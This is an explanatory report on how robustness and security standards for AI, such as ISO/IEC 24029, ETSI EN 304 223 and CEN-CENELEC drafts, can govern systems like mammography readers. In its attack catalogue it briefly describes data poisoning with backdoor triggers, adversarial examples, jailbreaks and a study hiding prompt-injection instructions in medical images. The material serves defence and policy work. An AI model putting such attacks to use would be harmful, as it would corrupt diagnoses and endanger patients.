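# Robustness and Security Standards for AI Models as a Tool of Governance

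## What are robustness and security standards, and how can a standard govern AI?

Robustness and security standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are published technical documents about how well an AI model keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it, and how well its owner protects it from tampering and theft. International bodies, government agencies and industry associations write these standards, most of which are voluntary. They matter for governance because lawmakers, regulators, buyers and courts can attach consequences to them, so a standard may determine which products reach the market.

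Electrical goods, medical devices and computer networks have had standards for decades, but standards for AI models are harder to write. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes the rules by hand, so reading the code does not reveal what the model will do with a new input. Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. An AI standard therefore cannot simply specify a proven design, and has to rely on tests, procedures and controls on access.

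### Three failures of a program that reads scans

A clinic might use a program to read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. The program scores each image, and the clinic chooses a threshold and calls back any woman whose image scores above it for further tests.

An AI program's accuracy can drop when a clinic changes its X-ray machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used Siemens, GE and Philips machines. They simulated a clinic in which the program alone decides whom to recall, which no real clinic could lawfully do. The best single threshold for the whole collection was 23 on a scale of 0 to 100. At that threshold, the program caught 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% of those on the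 Philips machine, where it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found. A separate, lower threshold for Philips raised the figure only to 77.1%. These percentages are rough because the Philips group contained just 35 cancers. The difference in scores is more certain, with a median of 3 on Philips images, compared with 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE. According to an executive of the vendor, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

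An AI model can perform differently on a newer machine, even one from the same manufacturer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that Google's mammography system would recall 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older one. When they ran the system in the background at 12 London screening sites, it flagged so many women that they had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. The steepest fall was in a model that Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) trained on Hologic images to identify dense breast tissue, described in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*. On a measure where 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means guessing, it scored 0.98 on other Hologic images, a fairly good 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on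 GE images. Some models are not affected this way, so somebody has to test whether a given change of equipment does harm. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a model that outlines tumours on tissue slides did about equally well on five different scanners, with average scores between 82.9% and 84.6%.

*Robustness* is the degree to which a model or system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built for. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses a similar definition from an international technical specification, in which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".

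*Adversarial robustness* means robustness to inputs that someone has deliberately designed to cause failure. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested it in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They built a diagnosis model, then trained other networks to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. Of the 363 original images that the model had classified correctly, the doctored versions reversed its diagnosis on 251, or 69.1%. Hiding a cancer worked better than faking one, and succeeded in 42 of 44 cases. Five breast radiologists, looking at a mixture of real and doctored images, spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. This was a laboratory demonstration on the researchers' own model, and nobody's diagnosis depended on it.

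In the last failure, which is hypothetical, a thief copies the program's weights from the vendor's server. The clinic notices nothing, because the program reads scans as well as before. But the thief can now run the model without permission, search at leisure for inputs that fool it, and perhaps recover information about the patients whose scans were used to train it. Preventing this is part of *model security*, which means protecting a model, its data and its weights against tampering, disclosure, theft and loss of service.

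The doctored mammogram also shows why a standard has to distinguish the *model* from the *system*. The model is the trained component, and the system is the model together with its software, data sources, tools and interface. A model that reports a tumour where the image shows a convincing one is, in a sense, working correctly, and extra training may not help much if specialists cannot see the forgery either. Tighter access controls on the image archive would help, as would a digital signature that exposes any alteration, and both belong to the system. The threshold in the Swiss study is also part of the system, since moving it changed how many cancers the program missed without changing the model's weights. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observe in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act's robustness and security duties for high-risk uses apply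 to systems, while most of the technical research concerns models.

They also note that machine-learning researchers and the EU Act use "robustness" differently, which causes trouble. The researchers count resistance to attack as one kind of robustness, whereas the Act uses the word for resistance to accidents and faults and puts deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". The same doctored scan can therefore fall under either heading, depending on who wrote the document.

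### The attacks

Security engineers traditionally pursue three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data or the model. Integrity means that nobody can alter them, or manipulate the output, without authorisation. Availability means that the service works when its users need it. NIST considers an AI system secure if its protections against unauthorised access and use maintain all three. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks in much the same way, though they call confidentiality "privacy", and they add a category for misuse of generative models, which produce text or images. The three traditional aims don't clearly cover misuse, because a user can get round a developer's restrictions without stealing, altering or disabling anything.

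The attacks that standards have to deal with are these:

- Manipulated inputs change what a finished model sees. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The change may be a faint pattern of pixels that no person would notice, or something as thorough as a painted tumour. Most such attacks damage integrity, although some inputs simply force the computer to work so hard that the service slows down, which harms availability.
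- Data poisoning corrupts the material a model learns from, so that it later misbehaves. One form plants a backdoor: the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, produces the output the attacker wants.
- Model poisoning interferes with the model's parameters directly. The attacker might supply a ready-made component, or might take part in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together by sending in updates.
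- Prompt injection works on models that take instructions in ordinary language. The attacker places instructions in the input, either directly or inside a document, image or web page that the model will process. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, researchers hid instructions in medical images and made 594 attacks on four general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four proved susceptible. Newer models have since replaced them, but the route of attack remains open wherever a model reads material from strangers.
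- A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. Here the user is the attacker. When the injected instructions sit in a document, the user is more often the victim.
- Extraction draws secrets out through ordinary queries. An attacker may work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, reconstruct parts of that data, or copy the model's abilities or parameters by studying its outputs.
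- Theft of weights needs no clever queries. The thief breaks into a server, or bribes someone with access, and leaves with an exact copy.

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers that host a model to conventional cybersecurity. A developer who worked only from their catalogue would prepare for attackers who extract a model by querying it, but might overlook those who break into the computers and steal it. A security standard for AI therefore has to draw on both the catalogue and conventional cybersecurity.

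### What a standard contains

Under EU law, as Nolte and colleagues summarise it, a standard is a voluntary specification for products, processes or services. It may cover quality or performance levels, terminology and test methods. NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency in the US Department of Commerce, explains in *Role of Standards* (2024) that standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for guidelines. A firm that ignores a "should" can still claim to follow the standard.

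A *process requirement* is a rule about what the developer must do. For example, ISO/IEC, the partnership of the two main international standards bodies, has a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks (24029-3, 2025) that requires developers to identify, document and evaluate the risks to robustness. Developers comply by completing these steps, regardless of what they find.

A *performance requirement* is a rule about what the model must achieve. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, gives the example of IEEE 2846, a standard for automated driving built around seven common traffic scenarios. The standard lists 23 attributes that an assessor can verify by inspection and six that only real-world driving can demonstrate. A numerical pass mark would be stricter. Kelly and colleagues set one for their own study: the program's sensitivity (the share of cancers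 it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy women it clears) could not fall more than 5% below those of the first human reader. The program passed when tested on 115,973 women. But the same program recalled many more women on the newer Hologic machine, so a pass mark means little unless the standard also specifies the conditions under which the model must reach it.

A *test method* specifies how to measure, and most of the ISO/IEC draft consists of such methods. The developer first lists the disturbances the network should withstand, which for a German speech recogniser might include background talk or a cheap microphone. The developer then chooses metrics and thresholds and justifies them in writing, tests each disturbance separately where possible, tests meaningful combinations, and repeats the tests with fresh data once the network is in use. Because the draft leaves the thresholds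 to the developer, two vendors of scan readers could both follow it fully while one tolerated twice as much loss of accuracy as the other.

A *management-system standard* covers an organisation's policies, division of responsibility and review habits. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a guide for software architects, describes it as certifiable, meaning that an outside body can confirm that a firm meets it. The certificate covers how the firm runs its AI work, not how any particular model copes with a Philips machine. Of these kinds of rule, only a performance requirement gives the patient any definite assurance about the result, and it needs a sound test method.

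### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Vassilev and colleagues state explicitly in their report that it creates no legal requirement, standard or defence. Many such documents carry similar notices. These documents gain force when someone with power over the developer adopts them.

Legislators have the most direct means of getting firms to follow a standard, because a statute can order firms to follow a named one. A statute can also reward firms for following a standard. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a product that meets an officially approved standard also meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. Firms can still prove compliance some other way, but few will want the extra work.

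Governments are also large customers. The US Department of Defense requires contractors who hold certain sensitive information to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a security document with no legal force of its own. A public health service could similarly refuse to buy a scan reader unless the vendor showed test results for the machines in its clinics.

Standards also spread through private contracts. Payment-card networks have used contracts to extend their data-security standard to shops around the world, largely without legislation. Yoo expects something comparable in AI, because different companies gather the data, train the model, adapt it and sell the finished service. Each depends on a component it did not make, and a standard gives them specific requirements to write into their contracts.

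Insurers can refuse cover, or charge more for it, when a firm lacks particular protections. Cyber insurers already ask applicants about their security controls. To use a standard well in these decisions, an insurer needs evidence that following it reduces claims, and that evidence is probably still limited for attacks on AI models.

Finally, a court may use a published standard to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. The consultancy KPMG suggests that NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a voluntary guide issued in preliminary draft, could become a benchmark for diligence in cybersecurity. But courts do not treat common practice as conclusive proof of reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although the trade had no general custom of carrying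 them. A developer that follows a weak standard may likewise be held liable.

These routes do not affect all companies equally. A company that gives its model away, sells nothing to governments and carries no insurance faces pressure only from legislation and lawsuits.

### Why policymakers use standards, and what they give up

Statutes are a poor place for technical detail. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness, but a parliament could not sensibly specify what that means for each type of system, such as X-ray machines. Yoo argues that standards bodies have better access to expertise, react faster than legislatures and can more easily win international acceptance.

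Standards are not always quick to produce. Formal ISO/IEC standards take roughly three years from proposal to publication, according to NTIA, and several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time. Agencies can move faster. NIST developed its voluntary risk-management framework in 18 months, with contributions from more than 240 organisations, and is now revising it. According to a note added to the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Because the framework can be changed without a vote in Congress, NIST can easily update it for new attacks, but a new administration can have it rewritten just as easily.

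Perhaps the strongest argument for standards is that they can provide shared tests. If each vendor measures robustness on its own images, a buyer cannot compare the results. NIST has tested the accuracy of privately developed face-recognition software since 2002, and NTIA credits this work with exposing differences in accuracy by race and gender in many of the algorithms.

In return, legislators hand part of the rule-making to technical bodies. NTIA reports concern that industry dominates these bodies and that outsiders struggle to get access to the standards, since buying the ones its commenters cited would have cost more than $1,700. It adds that these bodies hesitate to settle disputes about values and may not be equipped to. Yet the technical work involves choices about values anyway. Blum and colleagues chose their thresholds with the Youden index, a routine statistic that gives sensitivity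 and specificity equal weight. Because their data contained only 130 cancers among 22,673 mammograms, equal weight means that finding one more cancer counts as much as sparing about 173 healthy women a false alarm, a trade-off that may be reasonable but depends on values more than on technical expertise.

Yoo concedes that industry may capture the standard-setting process, or that it may become a race to the bottom, but replies that government rule-making has the same weaknesses. This seems fair about capture, but it does not settle who should decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer. NTIA argues that a standard that only measures risk cannot assure the public that the risk is acceptable, and that law or regulation has to set the limit separately. NTIA's view is more convincing for a choice like the one in the Swiss data.

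## What would a robustness standard have to specify?

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the first part of the main international series on the subject, defines robustness much as NIST does, except that performance must hold "under any circumstances". Nobody can test that, and every system that reads medical scans would fail because none can find a tumour in a completely black image. A testable requirement has to specify which performance must hold, against which changes, in what setting and within what tolerance. If a standard leaves any of these open, the developer decides it and has an interest in the answer.

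### How one classifier can both pass and fail

Suppose a vendor sells an image classifier that gets 95% of clean test images right. It scores 93% on slightly dark images, 88% on blurred ones and 61% on images from a new device. The numbers are invented, but the rule for judging them is real. Under the draft standard 24029-3, ISO/IEC would count a system as robust in a given respect if its performance drops by less than a threshold that the developer set before the test. With a threshold of five points, the verdict depends on which changes the developer listed:

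| Changes on the list | Lowest score | Drop from 95% | Five-point limit | Ten-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 93% | 2 points | Pass | Pass |
| Darkness and blur | 88% | 7 points | Fail | Pass |
| Darkness, blur and new device | 61% | 34 points | Fail | Fail |

Averaging can also hide the problem. If 90% of a customer's images are clean, 8% are blurred and 2% come from the new device, overall accuracy is 93.8%, well within the five-point limit. A clinic using the new device would still get wrong answers on 39% of the images it takes with it. The standard therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to each change or to the average.

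The choice of measure matters just as much. If 5% of the scans in a collection show a tumour, a program that calls every scan healthy is 95% accurate. Its accuracy stays at 95% under blur, on any device and under any attack, so it is perfectly robust by that measure, yet it is useless because it never detects a tumour. A standard needs to set a minimum level of performance under normal conditions, on a measure that suits the task, before it limits how far performance may drop.

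Even the word "drop" is ambiguous. Blurring 1,000 images might make 80 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy would fall by seven points, but 90 answers would have changed. ISO/IEC's draft allows developers to measure either the fall in performance or the percentage of individual cases that fail a test, so a model can pass on one measure and fail on the other with the same data.

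The number of test images also matters. An accuracy of 92% measured on 100 images has a margin of error of about five points either way, which is as large as the tolerance. On 10,000 images, the margin is about half a point. If a standard sets a numerical limit without a minimum sample size or a required level of confidence, some models will pass or fail by chance.

### Robustness of what, and to what

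Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, separate "robustness of what", meaning the performance that has to stay stable, from "robustness to what", meaning the changes it has to withstand. Their examples show that the relevant kind of performance depends on what the system is for. A video filter for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some harmless clips. A shop may accept false alarms if its cameras catch most thieves. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure for either system.

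The right requirement also depends on the kind of output. ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes stability, where the output must not change at all, from sensitivity, where it may change within set limits. A tumour label should be stable when someone rotates the image slightly. An insulin pump, an example from the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025), needs a sensitivity requirement because the dose has to vary, but only within the manufacturer's limits.

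Tamponi and colleagues say that the relevant changes depend on the use case, the data and the model. A program that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Images suffer from noise and blur, while text suffers from typos and unusual phrasing. A model's design also affects its weaknesses. For example, batch normalisation, a common training technique, can improve accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

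Specifying a change precisely is harder than naming it. AESIA describes a test for a program that detects false reports, in which the developer randomly changes 5% of the words in each report and checks whether the classification stays the same. In a 200-word report, that means changing ten words. If one of them is "not", the correct classification may change too, and if it does, a program that keeps its original answer is wrong. The standard therefore has to require changes that preserve the correct classification, and someone has to check that they do.

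Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of similar neural networks on medical images to show how much the setting matters. In one, researchers attacked a network that looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, using six methods at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a network to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both studies measured how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after the attack or the switch to American images. Although both concern robustness, a buyer can't infer anything about one from a good result in the other.

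Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, saying that tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology, whereas the X-ray program has to work on a new population. This is only partly convincing. The kidney program would also have to handle images from new scanners, and since researchers have already forged realistic mammograms, someone could presumably forge a chest X-ray. The two research teams may have been interested in different questions. A vendor could also cite the setting to justify running only the tests its product is likely to pass. A standard should therefore make the vendor start from a list of risks and give a reason for each one it does not test for.

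The setting also includes the hardware and the staff. A hospital may run a version of the model with less precise arithmetic to save computing power, and ISO/IEC's draft recommends checking whether this pushes the results past the thresholds. The draft also lets developers achieve robustness by organisational means, such as having the system detect unfamiliar images and hand them to a person. The classifier in the table could avoid its 61% score by refusing all images from the new device. That may be the safest solution, but the standard would then also have to limit refusals, because otherwise a system that refused every image would pass.

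### General rules, sector rules and a shared repository

Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General standards would set terms and principles for all AI systems. Sector standards would list the changes that can occur in a field, with their causes and possible remedies. A repository run by the European standards organisations would collect recommended tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, and vendors could propose new methods and share experience.

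A standard for breast screening could require vendors to test their programs on images from different makes and models of X-ray machine. The repository could provide test images from each machine and add images from new ones as they reach the market. The vendor of the program in the Swiss mammography study would then have had to report its results on Philips images separately, and clinics with Philips machines could have seen the problem before buying.

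But a general standard could have done much of this alone. Writing the rule "Test the product on every device you allow customers to use, and report the worst result" requires no knowledge of radiology. Tamponi and colleagues call the wish for standards that are both generic and sensitive to context "a hardly feasible ambition". That seems too pessimistic about the list of changes, but more plausible for the tolerance, because no single number could suit both cancer screening and sorting job applications. Sector committees would probably be most useful for setting those numbers.

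The repository is the weakest part of the proposal. Vendors would tend to suggest tests that their own products pass. Developers could also train on any test images published in it, after which a good score would mean little. Tamponi and colleagues want vendors' contributions to be "only informative" until the standards bodies adopt them. This is a sensible safeguard, but a vendor who quickly adopted a new test would gain no legal protection from doing so.

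European bodies are already writing some narrower standards, though not quite the kind Tamponi and colleagues want. One draft, prEN 18281, covers computer vision and has a public comment period of 10 April to 10 June 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a standard for measuring the quality of a system's results. The draft groups products by technology, so it applies to both mammograms and traffic cameras. A committee would still have to work out separately what a mammogram reader must withstand.

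### The worst case within a radius

Blur and changes of device occur by accident, so it makes sense to measure their typical effect. But adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, because an attacker searches for the most harmful change.

Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and δ a change to the image. The ordinary error is the share of test images for which f(x) ≠ y. The robust error at radius ε is

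**robust error(ε) = average over test images of max{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y]**

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. An image counts as a failure if any permitted change causes a misclassification. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error. It equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows.

A standard must also specify how to measure the size of a change to an image. One common measure, L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit on it permits a faint pattern across the whole image. Another, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it permits larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. "Robust at radius 0.5" is ambiguous unless the standard specifies both the measure and the scale of the pixel values.

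A very simple classifier shows why tiny changes can do so much damage. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can move every value by ε moves each one in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong answer, so the small effects add up, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all the weights are equally large, the attack shifts the total about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as random noise typically does. A model can therefore do very well on a test with random noise and still be easy for an attacker to defeat.

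### Attacks, samples and proofs

Developers can produce three kinds of evidence about the worst case, and they answer different questions.

Developers can attack the model themselves. If the attacks succeed on 26% of the images, robust accuracy is at most 74%, and a better attack could lower that figure. Weak attacks make a model look safer than it is, as Tamponi and colleagues also note. ISO/IEC's draft has a short passage that suggests measuring how often the model errs under a fixed maximum change to the input. It names some methods developers can use, but sets no minimum strength for the attack. One of the named methods, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in the most damaging direction. A developer could run only this method and report a flattering result.

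Statistical sampling tests many randomly chosen changes and estimates how often the model fails. If 3,000 independent samples produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This is useful evidence about noise or bad weather but much weaker evidence about attacks, since one failure in a million is enough for an attacker who knows how to find it. ISO/IEC's draft notes that such methods give no guarantee but can explore a much wider range of inputs than formal proofs.

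A formal proof covers every change within the radius, including those nobody has tried. In one method, a computer calculates a range that contains every value each part of the network could reach if every pixel varied within the radius. Suppose the network reports a tumour at any score above 0.5. If the calculated range for the score is 0.6 to 0.9, no permitted change can hide the tumour. If it is 0.4 to 0.9, the result is inconclusive, because the real range may be narrower and stay above 0.5. The calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method is often inconclusive for large networks.

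Attacks and proofs together give upper and lower bounds on a model's robust accuracy. If proofs cover 60% of the test images and attacks fail on 74%, the true robust accuracy is somewhere between those figures. A standard could require both numbers, and a wide gap would mean that the true figure was still very uncertain. Language models need other tests, because no simple measure of distance can show whether two sentences mean the same thing.

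### A certified radius, worked through

Randomised smoothing combines sampling with proof, and it works on large networks because it needs only the model's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tight form of its robustness guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The developer makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model classifies every copy, and the most common answer becomes the official one. Let p be the share of noisy copies that receive this answer or, in practice, a cautious lower estimate of that share. The official answer then cannot change as long as an attacker alters the image by less than

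**R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)**

in the L2 measure. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, a change of size r reduces the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In this example, a change of size 0.5 would still leave the winning answer with at least 91% of the copies. At size 1.16, the guaranteed share falls to 50% and the guarantee ends.

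To claim p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, a developer needs 688 noisy copies that all receive the same answer. The radius grows slowly as copies are added, and 100,000 copies in full agreement would raise it to only about 1.9. A clinic would have to run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each scan.

The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel of a greyscale scan from black to white is a change of size 1, which is within the radius, but turning two is a change of about 1.41, which is outside it. A painted tumour covers far more pixels than that, and images from another manufacturer's machine would differ almost everywhere. The certificate applies to one image at a time and only to the smoothed procedure, so it does not hold if the clinic runs the model without smoothing to save time. It guarantees that the answer stays the same,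 not that it is correct, so a scan in which the program missed a cancer can still be certified.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the model has to recognise noisy images. More noise allows larger certificates but leaves fewer correct answers to certify. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy on unattacked images was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

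Training a model on attacked images also tends to lower its accuracy on clean ones. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. RobustBench, one of the benchmarks that Tamponi and colleagues discuss, ranks models on it under a standard set of attacks, which may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network that gets about 95% of the clean images right gets roughly none right under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model that gets about 74% right under attack, and Amini and colleagues raised the record to about 75% later that year in *MeanSparse*. These models get about 94% of the clean images right, whereas the best ordinary models get about 99.5%.

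Even these record holders lose about 19 points under attack, so applying the five-point tolerance to this test would have excluded every usefully accurate model on the 2024 leaderboard. A committee could choose a smaller radius, allow a larger tolerance, or rely on controls outside the model.

Robust training may not be worth the accuracy it loses on unaltered images. If all errors count equally, the robust model gives more correct answers than the best ordinary one only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images, and few clinics can expect that many. But attackers choose their targets, and one forged scan of a particular patient could matter more than several random errors. The decision depends on who might attack and what they could gain, which no one writing a general standard can know.

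Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, offer a simple explanation for the trade-off. In their example, one clear feature of an image gives the right answer 95% of the time, while thousands of faint clues are each barely better than a guess but together are almost always right. A model trained in the ordinary way uses the faint clues, and an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes to the image. A model that ignores them is 95% accurate whether or not anyone attacks it. They proved that, in this example, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack.

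For real images, robustness may not require a loss of accuracy. ISO/IEC's draft cites research that links robustness to how clearly the classes are separated. If every picture of a cat were far from every picture of a dog, a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust, even if current training methods failed to find it. Standard-setters should therefore attribute the present loss of accuracy to current methods and revise their limits as those methods improve.

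### Where the standards stand

ISO/IEC's 2021 document, Part 1 of the 24029 series, is a technical report that gives background and imposes no requirements. It sets out six steps: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide whether the system has met its goals. If it has not, the developer returns to an earlier step and may "modify or add metrics". That is reasonable in research, but a vendor could use it to change the test after failing. The draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, is stricter because developers must set their thresholds first, although they may measure the model's baseline performance before doing so.

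Part 2 covers formal methods. The ballot on Part 3 ran until 27 April 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). These parts deal only with neural networks, but in May 2024 ISO/IEC received a proposal for a Part 5 that would extend the method to other kinds of AI.

Europe is also developing a robustness standard, but the work recently restarted under a new number. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness separately among the standards that the Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. Their joint committee first combined the two subjects in one draft, prEN 18229-2. The Serbian standards institute's record of that draft, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), describes general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular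 fields, which would have partly met what Tamponi and colleagues want. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the working group had finished its version and would soon send it to the Commission.

By July the plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, gives the subject of prEN 18229-2 as transparency and includes no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026 the committee began work on Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, according to DIN, the German standards institute. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists no draft of Part 5. Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, on logging, had gone out for public comment on 28 May.

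The change makes it easy to pick up the wrong document. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, although the summary describes requirements for transparency. AESIA's guide for Spanish companies, last revised in December 2025, also lists the forthcoming main robustness standard as Part 2. Until a draft of Part 5 appears, a company that sells a scan reader in Europe can follow published test methods, but it must decide for itself which machines to test and how much accuracy the program may lose.

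## What would a security standard require against tampering and manipulation?

Europe has developed security standards for AI faster than robustness standards. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, adopted a full AI security standard on 8 December 2025, and CEN and CENELEC released a draft for comment in May 2026. ETSI's standard sets duties for everyone who builds or runs an AI system or supplies its data. The CEN-CENELEC draft is narrower and addresses each type of attack on a high-risk system separately.

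### ETSI's 13 principles

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) grew out of a voluntary UK code of practice. It covers AI systems meant for real use, including generative ones, but not those that academics build only for research.

ETSI divides most of the work among three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its own records and runs it belongs to all three groups.

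The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 include a binding "shall", while the other 23 say only "should".

| Phase | Principle | Who mainly bears it | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, custodians | 4 of 5 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Developers, operators | 8 of 9 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 5 of 7 |
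| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 of 5 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, custodians | 6 of 7 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 of 6 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians | 6 of 6 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 of 6 |
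| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 of 6 |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users | Mostly operators | 4 of 5 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, operators | 2 of 4 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 of 4 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 of 2 |

ETSI is strictest about the supply chain, where all six provisions are requirements. Only three of the ten provisions on testing and monitoring are requirements, although these activities would show whether the other protections work.

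### What the provisions demand

Provision 5.1.2-2, the broadest, requires developers and operators to design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It doesn't specify how strong an attack the system must withstand or how often it may fail. Taken literally, it is probably impossible to meet, since even record-holding image classifiers fail on about a quarter of images under attack. ETSI accepts in another provision that AI systems will remain risky despite all controls. An assessor therefore has to read "withstand" as "withstand to a reasonable degree", and two assessors could easily disagree about whether the same product complies.

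Provision 5.1.2-6 is easier to check. When an AI system connects to other systems, developers and operators must give it only the permissions it needs and assess the risks of those permissions. An assistant that summarises invoices needs to read them, but not to delete them or make payments. An assessor can list the assistant's permissions and ask which function requires each one. This rule limits the damage from any successful attack, including attacks nobody has anticipated.

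The difference between "shall" and "should" in ETSI's standard matters a great deal for poisoned training data. Developers who train on public data "shall" document where it came from, how they obtained it and how they use it, because poisoning is usually discovered after training, if at all. But they only "should" record the address of each web page and the time they copied it. A developer could arguably comply by writing "public websites, collected in 2025". If someone later reported a poisoned page, that developer could not tell whether the model was trained on it, which is why ETSI recommends the detailed record.

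The monitoring requirements have a similar gap. Operators are required ("shall") to log what the system and its users do, but only advised ("should") to analyse the logs to detect attacks or unexpected behaviour. An operator can therefore comply even if nobody reads the logs until something has gone wrong.

Developers must also test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment. ETSI only recommends that the testers be independent, and it doesn't require any particular result. A developer that finds a weakness it cannot fix must tell the operators, who must tell their users. Operators choose controls based on cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance", so each company largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

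Some provisions are precise. For example, a developer that shares parts of a model must publish their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file. Altering the file changes its fingerprint, so an operator can check for tampering by recalculating the fingerprint and comparing it with the published one. This shows only whether the file is the one the developer released. If an attacker poisoned the model before release, the fingerprints would still match.

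### The CEN-CENELEC grid

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 (2026) is more closely tied to the law, because the European Commission requested it to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. DIN took comments in Germany until 15 July 2026, and the standards shop iTeh lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. Anyone can read the introduction, scope and table of contents for free, but DIN sells the full draft from €149.80.

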